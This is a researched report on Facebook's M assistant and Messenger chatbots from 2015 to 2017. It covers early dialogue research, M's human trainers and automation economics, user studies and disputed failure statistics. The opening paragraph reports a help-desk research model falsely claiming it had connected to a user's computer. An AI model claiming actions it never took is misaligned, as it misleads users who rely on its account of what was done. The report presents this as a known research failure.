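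The help-desk version was closer to what a business might want. In one printed conversation, it led a user through a connection problem to a fix. In another, the user said he was using Linux, and the model later asked whether he had Windows XP or Windows 7. It then offered to connect to his computer and said it had done so, although it could only write text. A florist's bot built this way would have confirmed orders it had never placed. Vinyals and Le acknowledged that these failures came from training the model to predict the next words, whereas people converse to exchange information and usually have a longer-term aim.

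Facebook's researchers were working on memory networks, which store each sentence of a text separately and search for those relevant to a question. An early version found the best match, then searched again for a sentence that fit both the question and the first match. *End-To-End Memory Networks* (2015) reports that making several passes over the stored sentences is important for good performance.

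To test these networks, Weston, Bordes and colleagues (2015), in *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering*, wrote a program that simulates a tiny world and generates stories about it. They used the stories to make 20 sets of questions, called the bAbI tasks. In an easy one, John is in the playground and picks up the football, and the network must say where the football is. Others involve pronouns, counting or finding a route. An improved memory network reached the pass mark of 95% on 16 of the 20 tasks, and a standard recurrent network passed none. The memory network had an advantage, because its training examples marked the relevant sentences, while the recurrent network's gave only the answers.

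The memory network got every pronoun question right, but this did not show that it could solve the florist's pronoun problem. The simulated world had a vocabulary of about 150 words, and a typical task involved four people, six places and three objects. Weston and colleagues warned that the tasks were no substitute for real data.

The restaurant experiment by Bordes and colleagues was much closer to the work of a shop's bot. The network had to ask for missing details, query a database and cope with customers who changed their minds. It handled changes of mind perfectly in simulation, but the simulated customers had at most four ways of saying anything. When the researchers introduced restaurants, cuisines and cities that were not in the training data, the share of full conversations without a mistake fell from 49.4% to zero. A shop that adds products every week would have the same problem.

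Real conversations were harder still. On recorded bookings between people and an automated system, the network chose the right response 41.1% of the time and completed no conversation without error. Hand-written rules, which were perfect in the simulation, chose correctly 33.3% of the time and also completed none. The last test used chats in which human operators booked restaurants for customers. The network only had to rank existing replies, and Bordes and colleagues counted it as correct if the right one was in its top ten. Even so, it got only 16.7% of responses and 1.2% of conversations right. The criterion is harsh in one respect, since a human operator could often have said something else just as good, but the results are still far below what a business needs.

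Some products did use neural networks. Facebook announced in November 2015 that it had added memory networks to M, where human trainers checked the results. By then, M had learned to ask first about the budget and destination when someone ordered flowers. The appeal was that no one had to write a rule for this, though a developer could have added the same two questions to a dialogue tree in a minute. *Production Ready Chatbots* (2017) describes a compromise that combines a sequence-to-sequence model with a hand-built conversation graph. The model can write a reply or suggest moving to another point in the graph, for example to call outside software.

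A small team had practical reasons to avoid neural networks even where they worked. Nichol suggested that deep learning might be "an application developer's worst nightmare", because developers can't simply add a fact or correct a single case. If the price of roses goes up, a developer can change one line of a dialogue tree, but a network that learned the old price from thousands of chats may keep giving it.

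Facebook's researchers acknowledged these limits publicly. In May 2016, a month after F8, Bordes and colleagues released a paper concluding that such systems still had to improve before they could reliably handle tasks like booking a table. A year later Weston told Scientific American that the technology was "not there because certain fundamental research is missing". Facebook's high expectations for bots in the spring of 2016 did not come from its own laboratory's published results.

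## Why could Facebook not automate its assistant M?

A neural network needs many examples of people booking tables by message to learn to do it, and in 2015 hardly any such records existed. Facebook built M partly to create them. Alex Lebrun, the founder of Wit.ai, who ran the AI team behind M, said at its launch that "the data we need is nonexistent". He planned to pay people to do whatever users asked, record how they did it, and train software on the records until it could do the work.

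Lebrun also chose not to limit what users could ask for. He explained that Siri and its competitors had a narrow range because AI was limited, and that his team wanted to start with "something more ambitious". A florist's bot had an intent for each task it could do and failed on all other requests. M accepted almost any legal request, and people handled the ones the software couldn't.

### How M answered a request

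A user tapped a button at the bottom of Messenger and wrote to M as if to a friend. The software interpreted the request and drafted one or more replies. These went first to a trainer, who was a contractor at Facebook's headquarters in Menlo Park. The trainer could approve a draft, edit it or write a different reply, and often made any phone call or purchase the request required.

According to Marcus, the software always tried first, but how much of the work it did varied a lot. It could fetch a joke from an online joke service, leaving the trainer only to decide whether it was funny, but when someone wanted a driving test appointment, the trainer had to phone the motor vehicle office.

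Facebook used both kinds of work as training data. BuzzFeed News' *Facebook Is Shutting Down M, Its AI Concierge* (2018) explains that approving a draft marked the system's answer as good, while rewriting it supplied a better answer to the same message. When trainers did a task themselves, Facebook recorded every step, including the websites they visited and what they said on the phone.

Users couldn't see whether a person or software was answering. When asked, M replied, "I'm AI, but humans train me." Quartz's *Facebook contractors are helping train a computer to do their jobs* (2015) reports that in one reporter's conversations with M, some of the better exchanges had delays that suggested a person was involved, while some that seemed mostly automatic went badly.

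The test needed a lot of staff. In Business Insider's *Facebook's new virtual assistant can do wonders* (2015), a Facebook spokesperson said M had "a few dozen" trainers. M had a few hundred users at the time, so there was very roughly one trainer for every ten users. Facebook gave different accounts of how long it would need the trainers. Popular Science's *Inside Facebook’s artificial intelligence lab* (2015) reported a hope that M would eventually need no humans, but Marcus said in November 2015 that there was "no configuration" of the service without them.

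In the same interview, Marcus "fiercely" rejected the suggestion that M was a person pretending to be a machine. He was partly right, because software drafted the replies. But if a trainer had to approve every reply, as he described, M completed no request without a human. The design agency Big Medium, summarising a 2017 article by the journalist Tom Simonite, describes a looser arrangement in which people took over only when the algorithms could not work out what a user wanted. An automation rate for M means little without knowing which arrangement it refers to.

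### From a few thousand examples to many millions

Lebrun expected to start with a few thousand examples, which was enough for Wit.ai's older algorithms. The first model would help M serve more people and so collect more data. At about a million examples, LeCun's laboratory could apply deep learning, which uses large neural networks. Lebrun expected to need trainers for years, but he thought their number would grow linearly while the number of users grew exponentially.

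Marcus expected to employ thousands of trainers in time, and Messenger had 700 million users at that point. If Facebook had hired 7,000 trainers and opened M to everyone, each trainer would have served 100,000 users instead of about ten, so the software would have had to take over nearly all of the work.

Marcus planned to automate one line of business at a time. For each, Facebook would estimate whether it needed another 10,000, 50,000 or a million requests, then decide whether the result was worth the effort. Flowers were an early success. Marcus said in November 2015 that six weeks earlier the software had been unable to draft good replies to someone ordering flowers. He said it could now suggest replies for most of the process, though trainers still checked them.

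Automating restaurant bookings went much worse. Facebook's AI researchers first estimated that M would need tens of thousands of queries before it could book a table without human help. A person with knowledge of the planning told The Information that they later raised the estimate to many millions. The statistician Jeff Leek discussed what appears to be the same report in *Should I make a chatbot or a better FAQ?* in October 2016, so the estimate had grown roughly a hundredfold within 14 months of M's launch.

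M's test was too small to supply that much data. Quartz's *Facebook is shuttering M, its personal assistant* (2018) puts the number of people with access at about 2,000, while other reports go as high as 10,000. If 10,000 people each sent M five requests a day, and one request in twenty was for a restaurant, Facebook would have collected 2,500 restaurant requests a day and taken five and a half years to reach five million. With 2,000 users it would have taken 27 years. Facebook could have let in more people, but then it would have needed more trainers before it had the data to replace any of them.

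The Information's source did not explain why the estimate rose, but the restaurant experiment by Bordes and colleagues suggests some reasons. Its hardest test used chats from an unnamed, human-run booking service. The service was probably M, because the paper thanks Lebrun and Laurent Landowski, who later led M, for help with the data. If so, Facebook already had about 4,000 restaurant chats, roughly as many as Lebrun had wanted for a first model, and its best network still got almost none of them entirely right.

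The network also did only a little better than a much simpler program, which found the most similar customer message in the training data and ranked the replies operators had given to that message. The simpler program had the right reply in its top ten 13.4% of the time, compared with 16.7% for the network.

These chats were much less orderly than the simulated ones. Customers wandered off the subject or wanted a recommendation instead of a booking, and operators sometimes found a restaurant without using either of their usual services, Yelp and OpenTable. The data noted when an operator had consulted one of these services but not what it had shown. The network therefore saw the operator recommend a restaurant without seeing the list it was chosen from. (Facebook's own records may have been fuller, since the researchers had stripped out names and other details to protect users.)

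### Why recording the trainers was not enough

Restaurant bookings are a common request, but M also had to handle a long tail of requests that were each rare but together made up much of the demand. Facebook employees asked M for piñatas and for a series of visits from moving companies. One asked M to redecorate a colleague's desk in a French style, and within a day the desk had a baguette and a beret on it.

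Lebrun saw such requests as the reason to have M at all. He told Popular Science that M's "true added value" was that it could do what users wanted even if this was "a little bit specific or weird". These requests were also the hardest to automate, because each produced few examples.

A simple model shows how severe the problem can be. Suppose that users make a million different kinds of request, and that the $k$th most common kind is $1/k$ times as common as the first. Word frequencies follow roughly this pattern, and it is only an assumption that M's requests did. The share of all requests that belong to kind $k$ is then

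$$p_k = \frac{1}{k\,H}, \qquad H = 1 + \frac{1}{2} + \dots + \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 14.4$$

Lebrun said his researchers could automate drawing pictures, one of the odder things M did, with a few hundred examples. Suppose 300 examples are enough for any kind of request. In a million recorded requests, the most common kind would appear about 69,000 times, the 232nd most common 300 times and the 10,000th only seven times. Facebook could therefore automate about 230 kinds, which would make up 42% of all requests.

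| Recorded requests | Kinds with at least 300 examples | Share of all requests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 230 | 42% |
| 10 million | 2,300 | 58% |
| 100 million | 23,000 | 74% |
| 1 billion | 230,000 | 90% |

Each extra 16 percentage points takes ten times as much data. The model also understates Facebook's difficulty, since 300 examples is far below the researchers' estimate for restaurants.

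It is too harsh in treating every kind of request as a separate problem. Ordering a piñata has a lot in common with ordering flowers, and software that could apply what it had learned from one to the other would need far fewer examples of each. Lebrun's hopes for deep learning depended on this ability. But the networks of 2016 were bad at it, as Bordes and colleagues had found when they introduced unfamiliar restaurants and cities.

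More detailed records would not have helped much with rare tasks. A recording of a trainer's call to a cable company covers one conversation with one employee, and the next employee may ask something else. When M launched, Dennis Mortensen, whose start-up x.ai offered an assistant that scheduled meetings, suggested that having people work alongside the software might slow its progress, because Facebook could end up with small automated tools, and data suited to them, that a finished assistant would not need. He still thought the trainers could be a shortcut if Facebook planned the recording of their work well.

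Users also asked for harder things whenever M succeeded. Lebrun had predicted in 2015 that M would face harder tasks as its software took on more of the work. Harder requests can hold the automation rate down even as the software improves. Suppose M completes 30 of a user's 100 requests on its own, and improvements raise that to 60. If the pleased user then sends another 100 requests, all too hard for the software, the rate falls back to 30%, and the trainers have 140 requests to handle instead of 70.

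In January 2018, Wired reported one anonymous source's estimate that M had never got above 30% automation. The estimate came without a definition of what counted as automated, and it is separate from The Information's similar figure for Messenger bots. It is still plausible. GoButler, a smaller assistant that also combined people with software, had cut its contractors from 60 to 40 by November 2015, according to its chief executive, which suggests that software had taken over about a third of the work.

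Facebook could have limited M to common requests, and it did make some cuts. By November 2015 M had stopped sending free lattes and drawing pictures from photographs. Some of its refusals had nothing to do with weak AI. M would not look up optometrists on Yelp, for example, and Marcus said that a company of Facebook's size had to be more careful than a start-up. But limiting M to what software could do alone would have produced another Siri, which Lebrun had set out to avoid.

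### What opening M to everyone would have cost

Within weeks of the launch, Smith wrote that the AI would have to be good enough to relieve the human staff before M could reach even a fraction of Messenger's users, and that this "may take a while".

Facebook did not publish M's costs, so this estimate relies on assumptions. Messenger had 1.2 billion users in the spring of 2017. If 1% of them sent M one request on a given day, it would receive 12 million requests. If the software completed 30% of those, people would have to handle the other 8.4 million. At ten minutes each, that would take 84 million minutes, or 175,000 eight-hour shifts.

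| Automation rate | Eight-hour shifts per day |
|---|---|
| 30% | 175,000 |
| 50% | 125,000 |
| 95% | 12,500 |
| 98% | 5,000 |

M ran seven days a week, so filling 175,000 shifts a day would take 245,000 trainers working five days a week. For comparison, BuzzFeed News reported in January 2018 that Facebook had 3,500 content moderators and was hiring 4,000 more. Those 7,500 people would not be enough to staff M even at 95% automation.

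In *Teaching machines to see and understand* (November 2015), Facebook's chief technology officer, Mike Schroepfer, wrote that M could serve billions of people if the AI handled "the majority of requests" without help. On the assumptions above, an AI that handled half of them would still leave Facebook with 125,000 shifts a day to staff. To keep to Marcus's figure of thousands of trainers, Facebook would have had to automate about 98% of requests.

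The ten-minute average is the least certain of these assumptions. A trainer can approve a joke in seconds, while a call to a cable company might take an hour. But even with an average of two minutes, a rate of 30% would require 35,000 shifts a day.

Income could have covered some of the cost of M's trainers. Marcus suggested that florists and other businesses might pay Facebook for customers who came through M. If a trainer costs $20 an hour, ten minutes cost about $3.30, which a florist might well pay for a sale. But M was free to users, and it is harder to see who else would pay for a joke or for an hour on hold to cancel someone's HBO subscription. A human-assisted service that only sold things might have been affordable, but it would have lacked much of what made M appealing.

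Facebook kept the test small instead. M was still invitation-only in April 2017, which Statt, in *Facebook’s AI assistant will now offer suggestions inside Messenger*, attributed to the amount of resources the human help required. He was in the test and asked M whether he could invite more people, but it politely refused.

### What Facebook kept

On 6 April 2017 Facebook released M Suggestions to all Messenger users in the United States. Landowski and El Moujahid (2017), in *M Now Offers Suggestions to Make Your Messenger Experience More Useful*, called it "a completely automated version of M". It scanned users' conversations with friends, rather than taking messages addressed to it, and offered a button when it recognised something it could help with. If a friend wrote "Where are you?", it might offer to share the user's location.

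The first version of M Suggestions could also suggest stickers, payments, polls and plans to meet. Over the summer Facebook added birthday wishes, calls and saved links, and in September it added animated images and ready-made answers such as "yes" and "I think so". Analysts at Opus Research described M Suggestions as "dramatically scaled down", since the earlier M could choose a last-minute gift, buy it and have it delivered. They noted that the new tasks were all fairly easy to automate because the steps hardly varied.

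M Suggestions still misread conversations. It suggested making dinner plans to a CNNMoney reporter and her friend while they were discussing a novel with bloodless corpses. Another time, it responded to a description of a women's health problem with a vomiting sticker. People could ignore a bad suggestion, but a mistake by the original M could have booked the wrong flight. In effect, users were now doing the trainers' job, unpaid, by approving or rejecting what the software proposed.

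It is unclear how much M Suggestions owed to the trainers' records. Landowski and El Moujahid credited what Facebook had learned from the original M, which Chudnovsky called a "testbed" whose best parts the company would offer to more people, according to CIOL's *Facebook rolls out M suggestions powered by AI* (2017). The records may well have shown which phrases people use when they want to meet or pay each other. But Statt reported that the system looked for key words, and Facebook could have programmed it to recognise a phrase like "Where are you?" without two years of recorded errands.

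The partly automated flower orders were the best result Facebook described for the original M. The project probably also gave researchers the restaurant chats, which let them test their networks on real requests. By April 2017, when Facebook released M Suggestions, it was more cautious about how soon such networks would work. That month, *The long game towards understanding dialog* (Lebrun, Bottou and Baroni, 2017) described understanding dialogue as a long-term research goal, and Landowski thought it might take ten years or more.

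### Experiment or failed product

When Facebook closed M in January 2018, it said it had launched the project "to learn what people needed and expected of an assistant". Nine months earlier, Landowski and El Moujahid had called the original M a small experiment. Neither account mentioned that Facebook had hoped to offer the full assistant to the public.

Facebook had been open about its hopes for M in 2015. Marcus saw a good chance of extending M to a broad audience and added, "otherwise we wouldn't be doing it". Schroepfer wrote that Facebook could give everyone in the world a digital assistant.

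Facebook was already treating M as an experiment in 2015. Marcus said that year that M was in a very early phase, that the company wanted to find out what people would ask for, and that it would later have to decide which tasks to keep. Lebrun told Popular Science that Facebook's researchers could try new methods in M at almost no risk because the trainers would catch the mistakes. A closed test with a few thousand users is a sensible way to find out whether an assistant can be automated, and it spared hundreds of millions of people a product that did not work.

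Facebook therefore ran M as an experiment but wanted it to become a product. The length of the test suggests that Facebook wanted more than research. A few months of requests would have been enough to learn what people wanted from an assistant, but Facebook paid contractors to answer them around the clock for more than two years.

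## What happened when people used the Messenger bots?

M's trainers could correct a bad answer before the user saw it. The bots that outside developers brought to Messenger in April 2016 answered users directly, and reviewers found their limits within minutes.

### The launch reviews

Tim Peterson of MarTech tried Poncho, the weather bot Marcus had shown on stage, on the day it became available. It asked where he was, and he typed "Venice, ca". The bot replied that this didn't look right and asked again. He tried his postcode, then "California", then "Here". On the seventh try he typed "Los Angeles" and got a forecast. Messenger had a location-sharing feature, but it was three menu screens away and might not have helped. Griffith wrote in Fortune (2016) that she had sent Poncho a pin of her location and the bot still could not identify it.

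The bots were also slow. In *Facebook's new Messenger bots are the slowest way to use the internet*, Statt described a notice that Poncho "typically replies within an hour". The Wall Street Journal's bot, which promised "instant" market coverage, took about four minutes to answer his first message, though it sped up after that. Typing "weather" into his browser gave him the temperature in about a second. He thought slow bots could be useful for tasks like ordering food, where someone could send a few messages over 10 or 20 minutes while working.

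Poncho's chief executive, Sam Mandel, told MarTech that the team spent the following weeks adding Wit.ai, and that the bot could soon understand the vast majority of questions about the weather. But when Peterson went back after a few weeks, "venice, ca" still failed, though the bot now offered a list of things he could ask. In July, Digital Trends' *Facebook chat bots might be the future* found that Poncho could say when it would rain but not when the rain would stop. The user had to type "hourly forecast" and page through the results to find out.

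News bots had trouble finding stories on a requested topic. Joseph Lichterman of Nieman Lab asked the Washington Post's new bot for stories about Pokémon Go. It returned five unrelated stories, including ones about an Indiana Senate race, a mother's views on screen time and a kidnapping, according to his account quoted in Pixel Envy's *Remember the Halcyon Days of Facebook Bots?* The Post's head of product acknowledged the problem. CNN said people spent an average of two minutes with its bot, but Nieman Lab's *Remember Facebook Messenger bots?* described the response to news bots as tepid, with complaints about glitches, slow replies and too many notifications.

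The shopping bots had a harder job. The 1-800-Flowers bot that Zuckerberg had praised could not search when Digital Trends tried it. It offered categories, then ten bouquets at a time, and customers had to keep tapping "more options" to see others. The reviewer said he would use the website every time, even on a phone. SRCCON's *Session Transcripts* (2016) records an exchange, shown at the conference, in which a customer told the same bot that he was in Canada and asked whether it delivered there. The bot did not understand. He then typed "quit", "unsubscribe" and "please stop talking to me", and it replied to each message.

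Human staff did not always help. The Information reported that 1-800-Flowers customers often got answers from both the bot and an employee in the same conversation. A vice president of the company said the two "kept stepping on one another".

A better grasp of language would not have solved every problem. When Katie Notopoulos of BuzzFeed tried to buy shoes from the bot of Spring, a shopping service, it narrowed the choice to three options. As quoted in Pixel Envy's *Facebook’s Messenger Bots Are Frustrating*, she pointed out that some people hate shopping and would welcome this, but they are not the people who buy $400 shoes.

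Not all the reviews were bad. A Digital Trends reviewer asked the travel bot Hipmunk for flights on particular dates and was surprised to get them, along with hotels. But results usually took about two minutes. The reviewer thought the bot might be worth using on a phone, where there is less room to browse.

Facebook's choice of Poncho as a showpiece came to embarrass the company. At a TechCrunch Disrupt conference, the journalist Josh Constine told Chudnovsky on stage that the cat bot was "so dumb", and that he found it annoying to see Facebook present it as a model for other bots. "Well, I just learned that you don't like Poncho," Chudnovsky replied, according to Inverse.

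### What the user studies found

Reviewers look for faults, and most spent a few days at most with the bots. *Evaluating and Informing the Design of Chatbots* (Jain, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) reports a more careful test from February 2017. The researchers recruited 16 people in India who had never used a chatbot and gave them eight Messenger bots, including Poncho, CNN, a travel agent, a fashion shop and a quiz. The participants had to use each bot for at least three to five minutes on each of three days, with no set tasks. The researchers then interviewed them and analysed almost 10,000 messages.

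The study's set-up favoured the bots. Each bot was the highest-rated in its category on a bot directory, among those that worked in India and had more than 1,000 Facebook likes. The participants were technology enthusiasts who opened Messenger at least every four hours. Even so, Jain and colleagues concluded that the bots had not met expectations and that participants did not see themselves using most of them again.

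Some of the bots' failures were typical of keyword-matching programs. One participant asked the fashion bot for shirts that were not red and got red shirts. Another asked for eyeliner and got socks. A third found that CNN's bot did not understand "weather", "Pakistan" or "migrations". The fashion bot did understand "in red" as a follow-up to "shoes", and the travel bot could interpret "second Sunday of march". Still, one participant preferred flight-booking websites because he could look through hundreds of flights quickly.

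Poncho came first in the participants' rankings, with an average position of 3.1 out of 8, and CNN came last with 6.3. This was ten months after the launch reviews, and Poncho now handled requests such as "umbrella in Seattle". Mitsuku, a bot made only for small talk, came second at 3.5, and Trivia Blast, a quiz that people played almost entirely by tapping buttons, came third at 3.7. Thirteen of the 16 participants put one of these two bots in the top half of their list and the other in the bottom half.

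The session counts are even more informative than the rankings. The researchers asked participants to use eight bots on three days each, or 24 sessions, and participants averaged 23.7. Only Poncho and Mitsuku had any fourth sessions, and Poncho's extra sessions mostly began with a weather notification. Mitsuku was the only bot that people went back to entirely without prompting.

The sixteen participants were educated professionals, none of them native English speakers, so they don't represent Messenger's billion users. But a smaller American study had similar results. Nielsen Norman Group, a usability consultancy, gave eight people a set of chat tasks, some with bots and some with human staff. According to Experientia's *Nielsen Norman Group on the user experience of chatbots*, the bots led users through simple, linear sequences and worked poorly whenever users departed from them.

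Voice assistants had caused similar disappointment. Luger and Sellen interviewed 14 users of Siri, Google Now and Cortana for *"Like Having a Really Bad PA"* (2016). According to Jain and colleagues' summary, people kept to simple jobs such as setting alarms, and the assistants gave them too little indication of what else was possible. Many complaints concerned speech recognition, which typed bots don't need, but users of both had trouble knowing what the program could do.

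For *Why People Use Chatbots* (2017), Brandtzaeg and Følstad asked 146 American chatbot users for their reasons. The most common was productivity, meaning quick and efficient help or information, ahead of entertainment, company and curiosity. Messenger's shopping bots were therefore competing on speed and convenience, where the reviewers had found them weakest.

### Why an empty text box misled people

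A florist's website has a menu, a search field and pictures of the flowers on sale, which show customers what they can do there, so they don't try to use it for unrelated requests. An empty text box accepts any sentence and doesn't show which ones the program can handle. Messenger users also wrote to bots in the same box they used to write to their friends, who could understand nearly everything.

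Users therefore had to guess what the bots could do, and they expected too much. Poncho had been built to give weather forecasts, but Mandel said that people expected it to "work like Siri" and do anything they asked, even though they did not really know what they wanted from it.

Users also couldn't tell why a request had failed. A bot that replied "I didn't catch that" might not offer the service, might offer it under another name, or might have failed to process a comma. MarTech's *Lost in translation* pointed out that you can ask a person which part they didn't catch. With Poncho, Peterson had to guess what had gone wrong. He tried the city, the postcode and the state, but the bot gave the same reply each time, so he learned nothing. A reviewer for Gizmodo Australia spent more time guessing what the bots would understand than talking to them.

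Digital Trends compared this to DOS, the operating system of early personal computers, which displayed "bad command or file name" when someone mistyped an instruction. People who used DOS every day learned its commands, but someone who sends flowers twice a year has little reason to memorise the vocabulary of a florist's bot.

In Jain and colleagues' study of 16 people, everyone worked by trial and error, and nobody mentioned looking up instructions. Twelve said they did not understand what Swelly, a bot for voting on everyday choices, was for. Three people wondered whether a failure was their own fault, and all three gave up on the bot concerned, though a developer reading the logs would see only that they had stopped writing.

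Messenger made this worse by showing a description of the bot and then removing it as soon as the user pressed "Get Started". It also had a permanent menu button, which none of the participants used. Poncho's developers partly fixed the problem by suggesting sample questions later in the conversation as well as at the start. Six participants specifically praised this.

Letting people type freely did little harm when the bot could give an acceptable answer to almost anything. When someone asked Mitsuku which of the 2016 presidential candidates was more popular, it replied, "The one who has the greatest number of fans and friends." Such evasions pleasantly surprised four participants, but a florist's bot has to give a definite answer when a customer asks whether the shop delivers to Canada.

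### Where the "70% failure rate" came from

In February 2017, The Information reported a figure of 30% for Messenger bots. Other outlets subtracted it from 100 and called the result a failure rate, and that 70% became the best-known statistic about the bots.

The reports differed on what the figure measured. Dice's *Bots* applied it to Messenger chatbots in testing, with the misprint "with human agents", evidently meant to be "without". Naked Security's *Facebook or Google* (2017), which relied on an account in The Register, applied the figure to bots that Facebook itself had designed.

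| Outlet | Whose bots | Where the figure came from |
|---|---|---|
| Dice | Chatbots on Messenger | Testing, as reported by The Information |
| Naked Security | Bots designed by Facebook | Tests, as reported by The Register |
| MediaPost | Messenger bots "in aggregate" | The Information, by way of another report |
| Digiday | Facebook's bots | Presented alongside a statement by Facebook |

A result from Facebook's own tests might cover a handful of bots, whereas an aggregate would have to cover more than 30,000, which outside developers ran on their own computers. Facebook could count the messages that passed through Messenger, but it would have struggled to know whether a customer who left to pay on a florist's website received the flowers. None of these accounts gives the number of requests, the bots involved or the criteria for counting a request as fulfilled.

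"Failure rate" is also a poor name for the 70% figure, because it includes requests that a bot passed to an employee who then gave the customer what he wanted. The same request would fail if the bot had no staff behind it. It isn't clear how the calculation would treat a bot that offers only buttons.

The Register wrote in March that the reports had "turned out to be true". It cited Facebook's new menus and the views of an entrepreneur who sold menu-driven bots. These point to a change of direction but do not confirm the number.

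The Information reported the 30% figure for bots on Messenger, apparently from tests. The reviews and user studies make it plausible, but it does not show that 70% of customers got nothing from the bots. It is also easy to confuse with M's reported automation rate, because the two figures are similar and The Information's article covered both M and the bots.

### How many people knew about bots, and how many came back

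A Harris Poll in November 2016 found that most Americans had no opinion of bots because they had never heard of them. Jain and colleagues cite a separate estimate that 84% of internet users had never used a chatbot.

A poll the following month for the shopping-technology company Retale seems to contradict this. Of about 500 Americans aged 18 to 34, 58% said they had used a chatbot, according to MediaPost. Roughly three in ten American adults were in that age group, so these users alone would make up about 17% of all adults. Harris found that only 22% of adults had heard of chatbots, so if both polls were right, at most one in fifteen older adults had heard of them. That is possible, but Retale's definition more likely explains the discrepancy. It covered any program that mimics human conversation using artificial intelligence, and a respondent could reasonably have included Siri. Among those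 who had used a chatbot, 55% named accuracy in understanding requests as the biggest challenge.

Figures on repeat use are scarcer, and they come from companies with bots to promote. Mandel said in March 2017 that about 60% of the people who started a conversation with Poncho resumed it within a week, and compared this to the figures for apps. That is a good result, but Poncho offered from the start to send a forecast every morning and evening, so some of those people were probably answering a notification. A week is also a short time for judging whether people had made a habit of using the bot.

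Time spent is harder still to interpret. People could have spent CNN's two minutes reading the news or trying to find it. This measure would also count Peterson's seven attempts to tell Poncho where he lived as high engagement.

Facebook had better information about bot use than it released. Dice noted that by March 2017 Facebook was giving developers a tool that showed how often people blocked, deleted or reported their bots. But *There are now more than 11,000 bots on Facebook Messenger*, in The Verge, pointed out that Facebook gave no usage figures when it announced the first 11,000 bots. Its later announcements counted bots and messages, but not how many people used a bot in a given month or what share of them were still using it a month later. Without those figures, nobody outside Facebook could tell whether too few people tried the bots or too few kept using them.

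### The bots people went back to

Some bots did find an audience. Users gave theScore's bot the name of a sports team, and it sent them the team's results and news as they came in. It could handle no other requests, but Digital Trends thought it a pretty good alternative to installing a sports app. Poncho's daily forecasts worked the same way. Users had to make themselves understood only once, and after that the bot messaged them first.

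Entertainment bots did well too. The film studio Lionsgate made a bot that played Alpha 5, a robot from *Power Rangers*, whose scripts allowed for 25 different reactions to a question. The studio told MarTech that hundreds of thousands of people had used it, for four to five minutes at a time. A Kik bot for the horror film *Insidious* averaged more than 60 messages per user. Another Kik bot, for the American Music Awards, exchanged over 1.2 million messages, with each user sending 11 to 13 on the day of the show and the day after. These are the companies' own numbers, and they show only that people will play for a while with a bot tied to a film or an awards show, not that they will keep using it.

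The *Insidious* bot took free text and the awards bot relied on buttons, so the input method does not explain why they did better than the shopping bots. Kik's director of partnerships said she could not tell which kind got more use. Misunderstandings did users of the successful bots little harm. An odd answer from a film character may even be amusing, but a misunderstanding wastes the time of someone trying to send flowers and leaves the order unplaced.

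The alert bots were also useful every day. Most Messenger bots did one job, and Glaser (2017), in *Less chat, more info*, asked how many times a week anyone would use a bot that orders pizza. People want to know the weather every morning, so Poncho could become a habit even though its range was narrow. Mandel, whose bot had one of the better records, said in March 2017 that the biggest disappointment of the past year was "that more people are not using bots".

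## What else held the bots back besides weak language understanding?

Poncho had become better at understanding weather questions, but Mandel still did not have the audience he wanted. Developers, investors and reporters also blamed the stall on the interface, the difficulty of finding bots, the cost of running them, Facebook's policy changes and the rise of voice assistants.

### Typing against tapping

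Eight days after F8, *Conversational UIs* (Grover, 2016) gave tap counts that supported Livingston's point about the work of typing an order. Grover, who worked on WeChat in China, compared two ways of ordering a pizza. The customer's side of an example conversation on the home page of Microsoft's Bot Framework took more than 73 taps. A real order from Pizza Hut's WeChat account took him 16, including six to enter his payment PIN and one to dismiss some instructions.

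Counting taps exaggerates the difference between Microsoft's bot and Pizza Hut's page, because people type each letter of a familiar word faster than they choose an option on an unfamiliar page. At three letters a second, 73 taps take less than 25 seconds. Grover's stronger point is that Pizza Hut's page let him see the number of slices, the toppings, the delivery address and the price, whereas the bot asked for one choice after another. He thought the bot had copied human conversation, including "please" and "thank you", for a task that ends in a single call to an ordering system.

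Usage data from Dashbot (2017), a company that sold analytics to bot developers, seem to contradict him. Dashbot's chief executive, Arte Merritt, reported in VentureBeat's *Do bot metrics change over time?* that taps on buttons made up about half of the messages in an average Facebook bot. He then compared bots whose share of taps was more than one standard deviation above the average with bots at least as far below it. The bots that relied on buttons had about half as many sessions per user per month. The results varied greatly by category:

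| Kind of bot | Input that went with more sessions | Approximate ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Social, including dating | Free text | 11 to 1 |
| Reference | Free text | 6.5 to 1 |
| Health and fitness | Free text | 4 to 1 |
| Games | Buttons | 3 to 1 |
| Shopping | Buttons | 1.5 to 1 |
| Entertainment | Buttons | 1.5 to 1 |

The overall result may reflect the mix of bots more than the effect of buttons. People use a dating bot to chat, and probably open it more often than a florist's bot. Among shopping bots, on which the industry had placed its hopes, those with more buttons did better. Sessions are also a poor measure of a shop's success, since a customer who needs three attempts to order flowers counts as three times as engaged as one who succeeds on the first. Dashbot's figures therefore fit Grover's argument about buying things, but they don't support a general rule that people prefer tapping.

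### What Western companies copied from WeChat

WeChat inspired much of the enthusiasm for bots. Marcus named its ecosystem as his model for Messenger, according to PYMNTS, and WeChat also inspired Lu at Microsoft. Grover argued that WeChat's admirers misunderstood why it worked.

WeChat let businesses open "official accounts" in 2012, and the early ones ran on messages. Customers typed a number to choose an option, as on an automated phone line. The accounts could also respond to keywords, but typing those in Chinese was even more trouble than typing a number.

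WeChat then added features to the accounts. Some made them more conversational, such as speech recognition, software that analysed typed questions and a way to pass customers to human staff. Others had little to do with conversation: a fixed menu with three tabs, web pages that identified the customer automatically, payments, and QR codes that restaurants could use to identify a customer's table. Grover reports that the non-conversational features were far more successful. Customers liked official accounts because they could skip installing an app, logging in and entering payment details. By 2016 there were more than eight million accounts.

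*The Conversational Economy*, an essay from the venture capital firm Greylock, likewise describes most businesses on WeChat as running small apps or one-way feeds. But it cites Grover in the same passage, so it is not independent evidence. Although Grover had inside knowledge of WeChat, he gives no figures for how much people used each feature.

If he was right, Western companies had copied the chat window and neglected what made WeChat convenient. Facebook's timetable partly supports his view. The dates below come from Facebook's notice of July 2016, VentureBeat's report on payments, He's *Messenger Platform 1.4* (2017), and Larionov.

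| Feature that WeChat had by April 2016 | When Facebook offered it to bot developers |
|---|---|
| Fixed menu | July 2016, with up to five items; March 2017, with menus inside menus |
| Payment inside the conversation | September 2016, and still a limited test in March 2017 |
| QR codes that carry details such as a table number | April 2017 |

Facebook first introduced menus so that people would not have to remember text commands. In March 2017 it let developers hide the text box, which He recommended as a way to avoid "having to interpret free-form input from the user". Emanuele Capparelli, whose Italian start-up BotCompany built bots for businesses, welcomed the change, telling VentureBeat that a bot without chat was better than one that "pretends it can handle messages and then fails 99 percent of the time".

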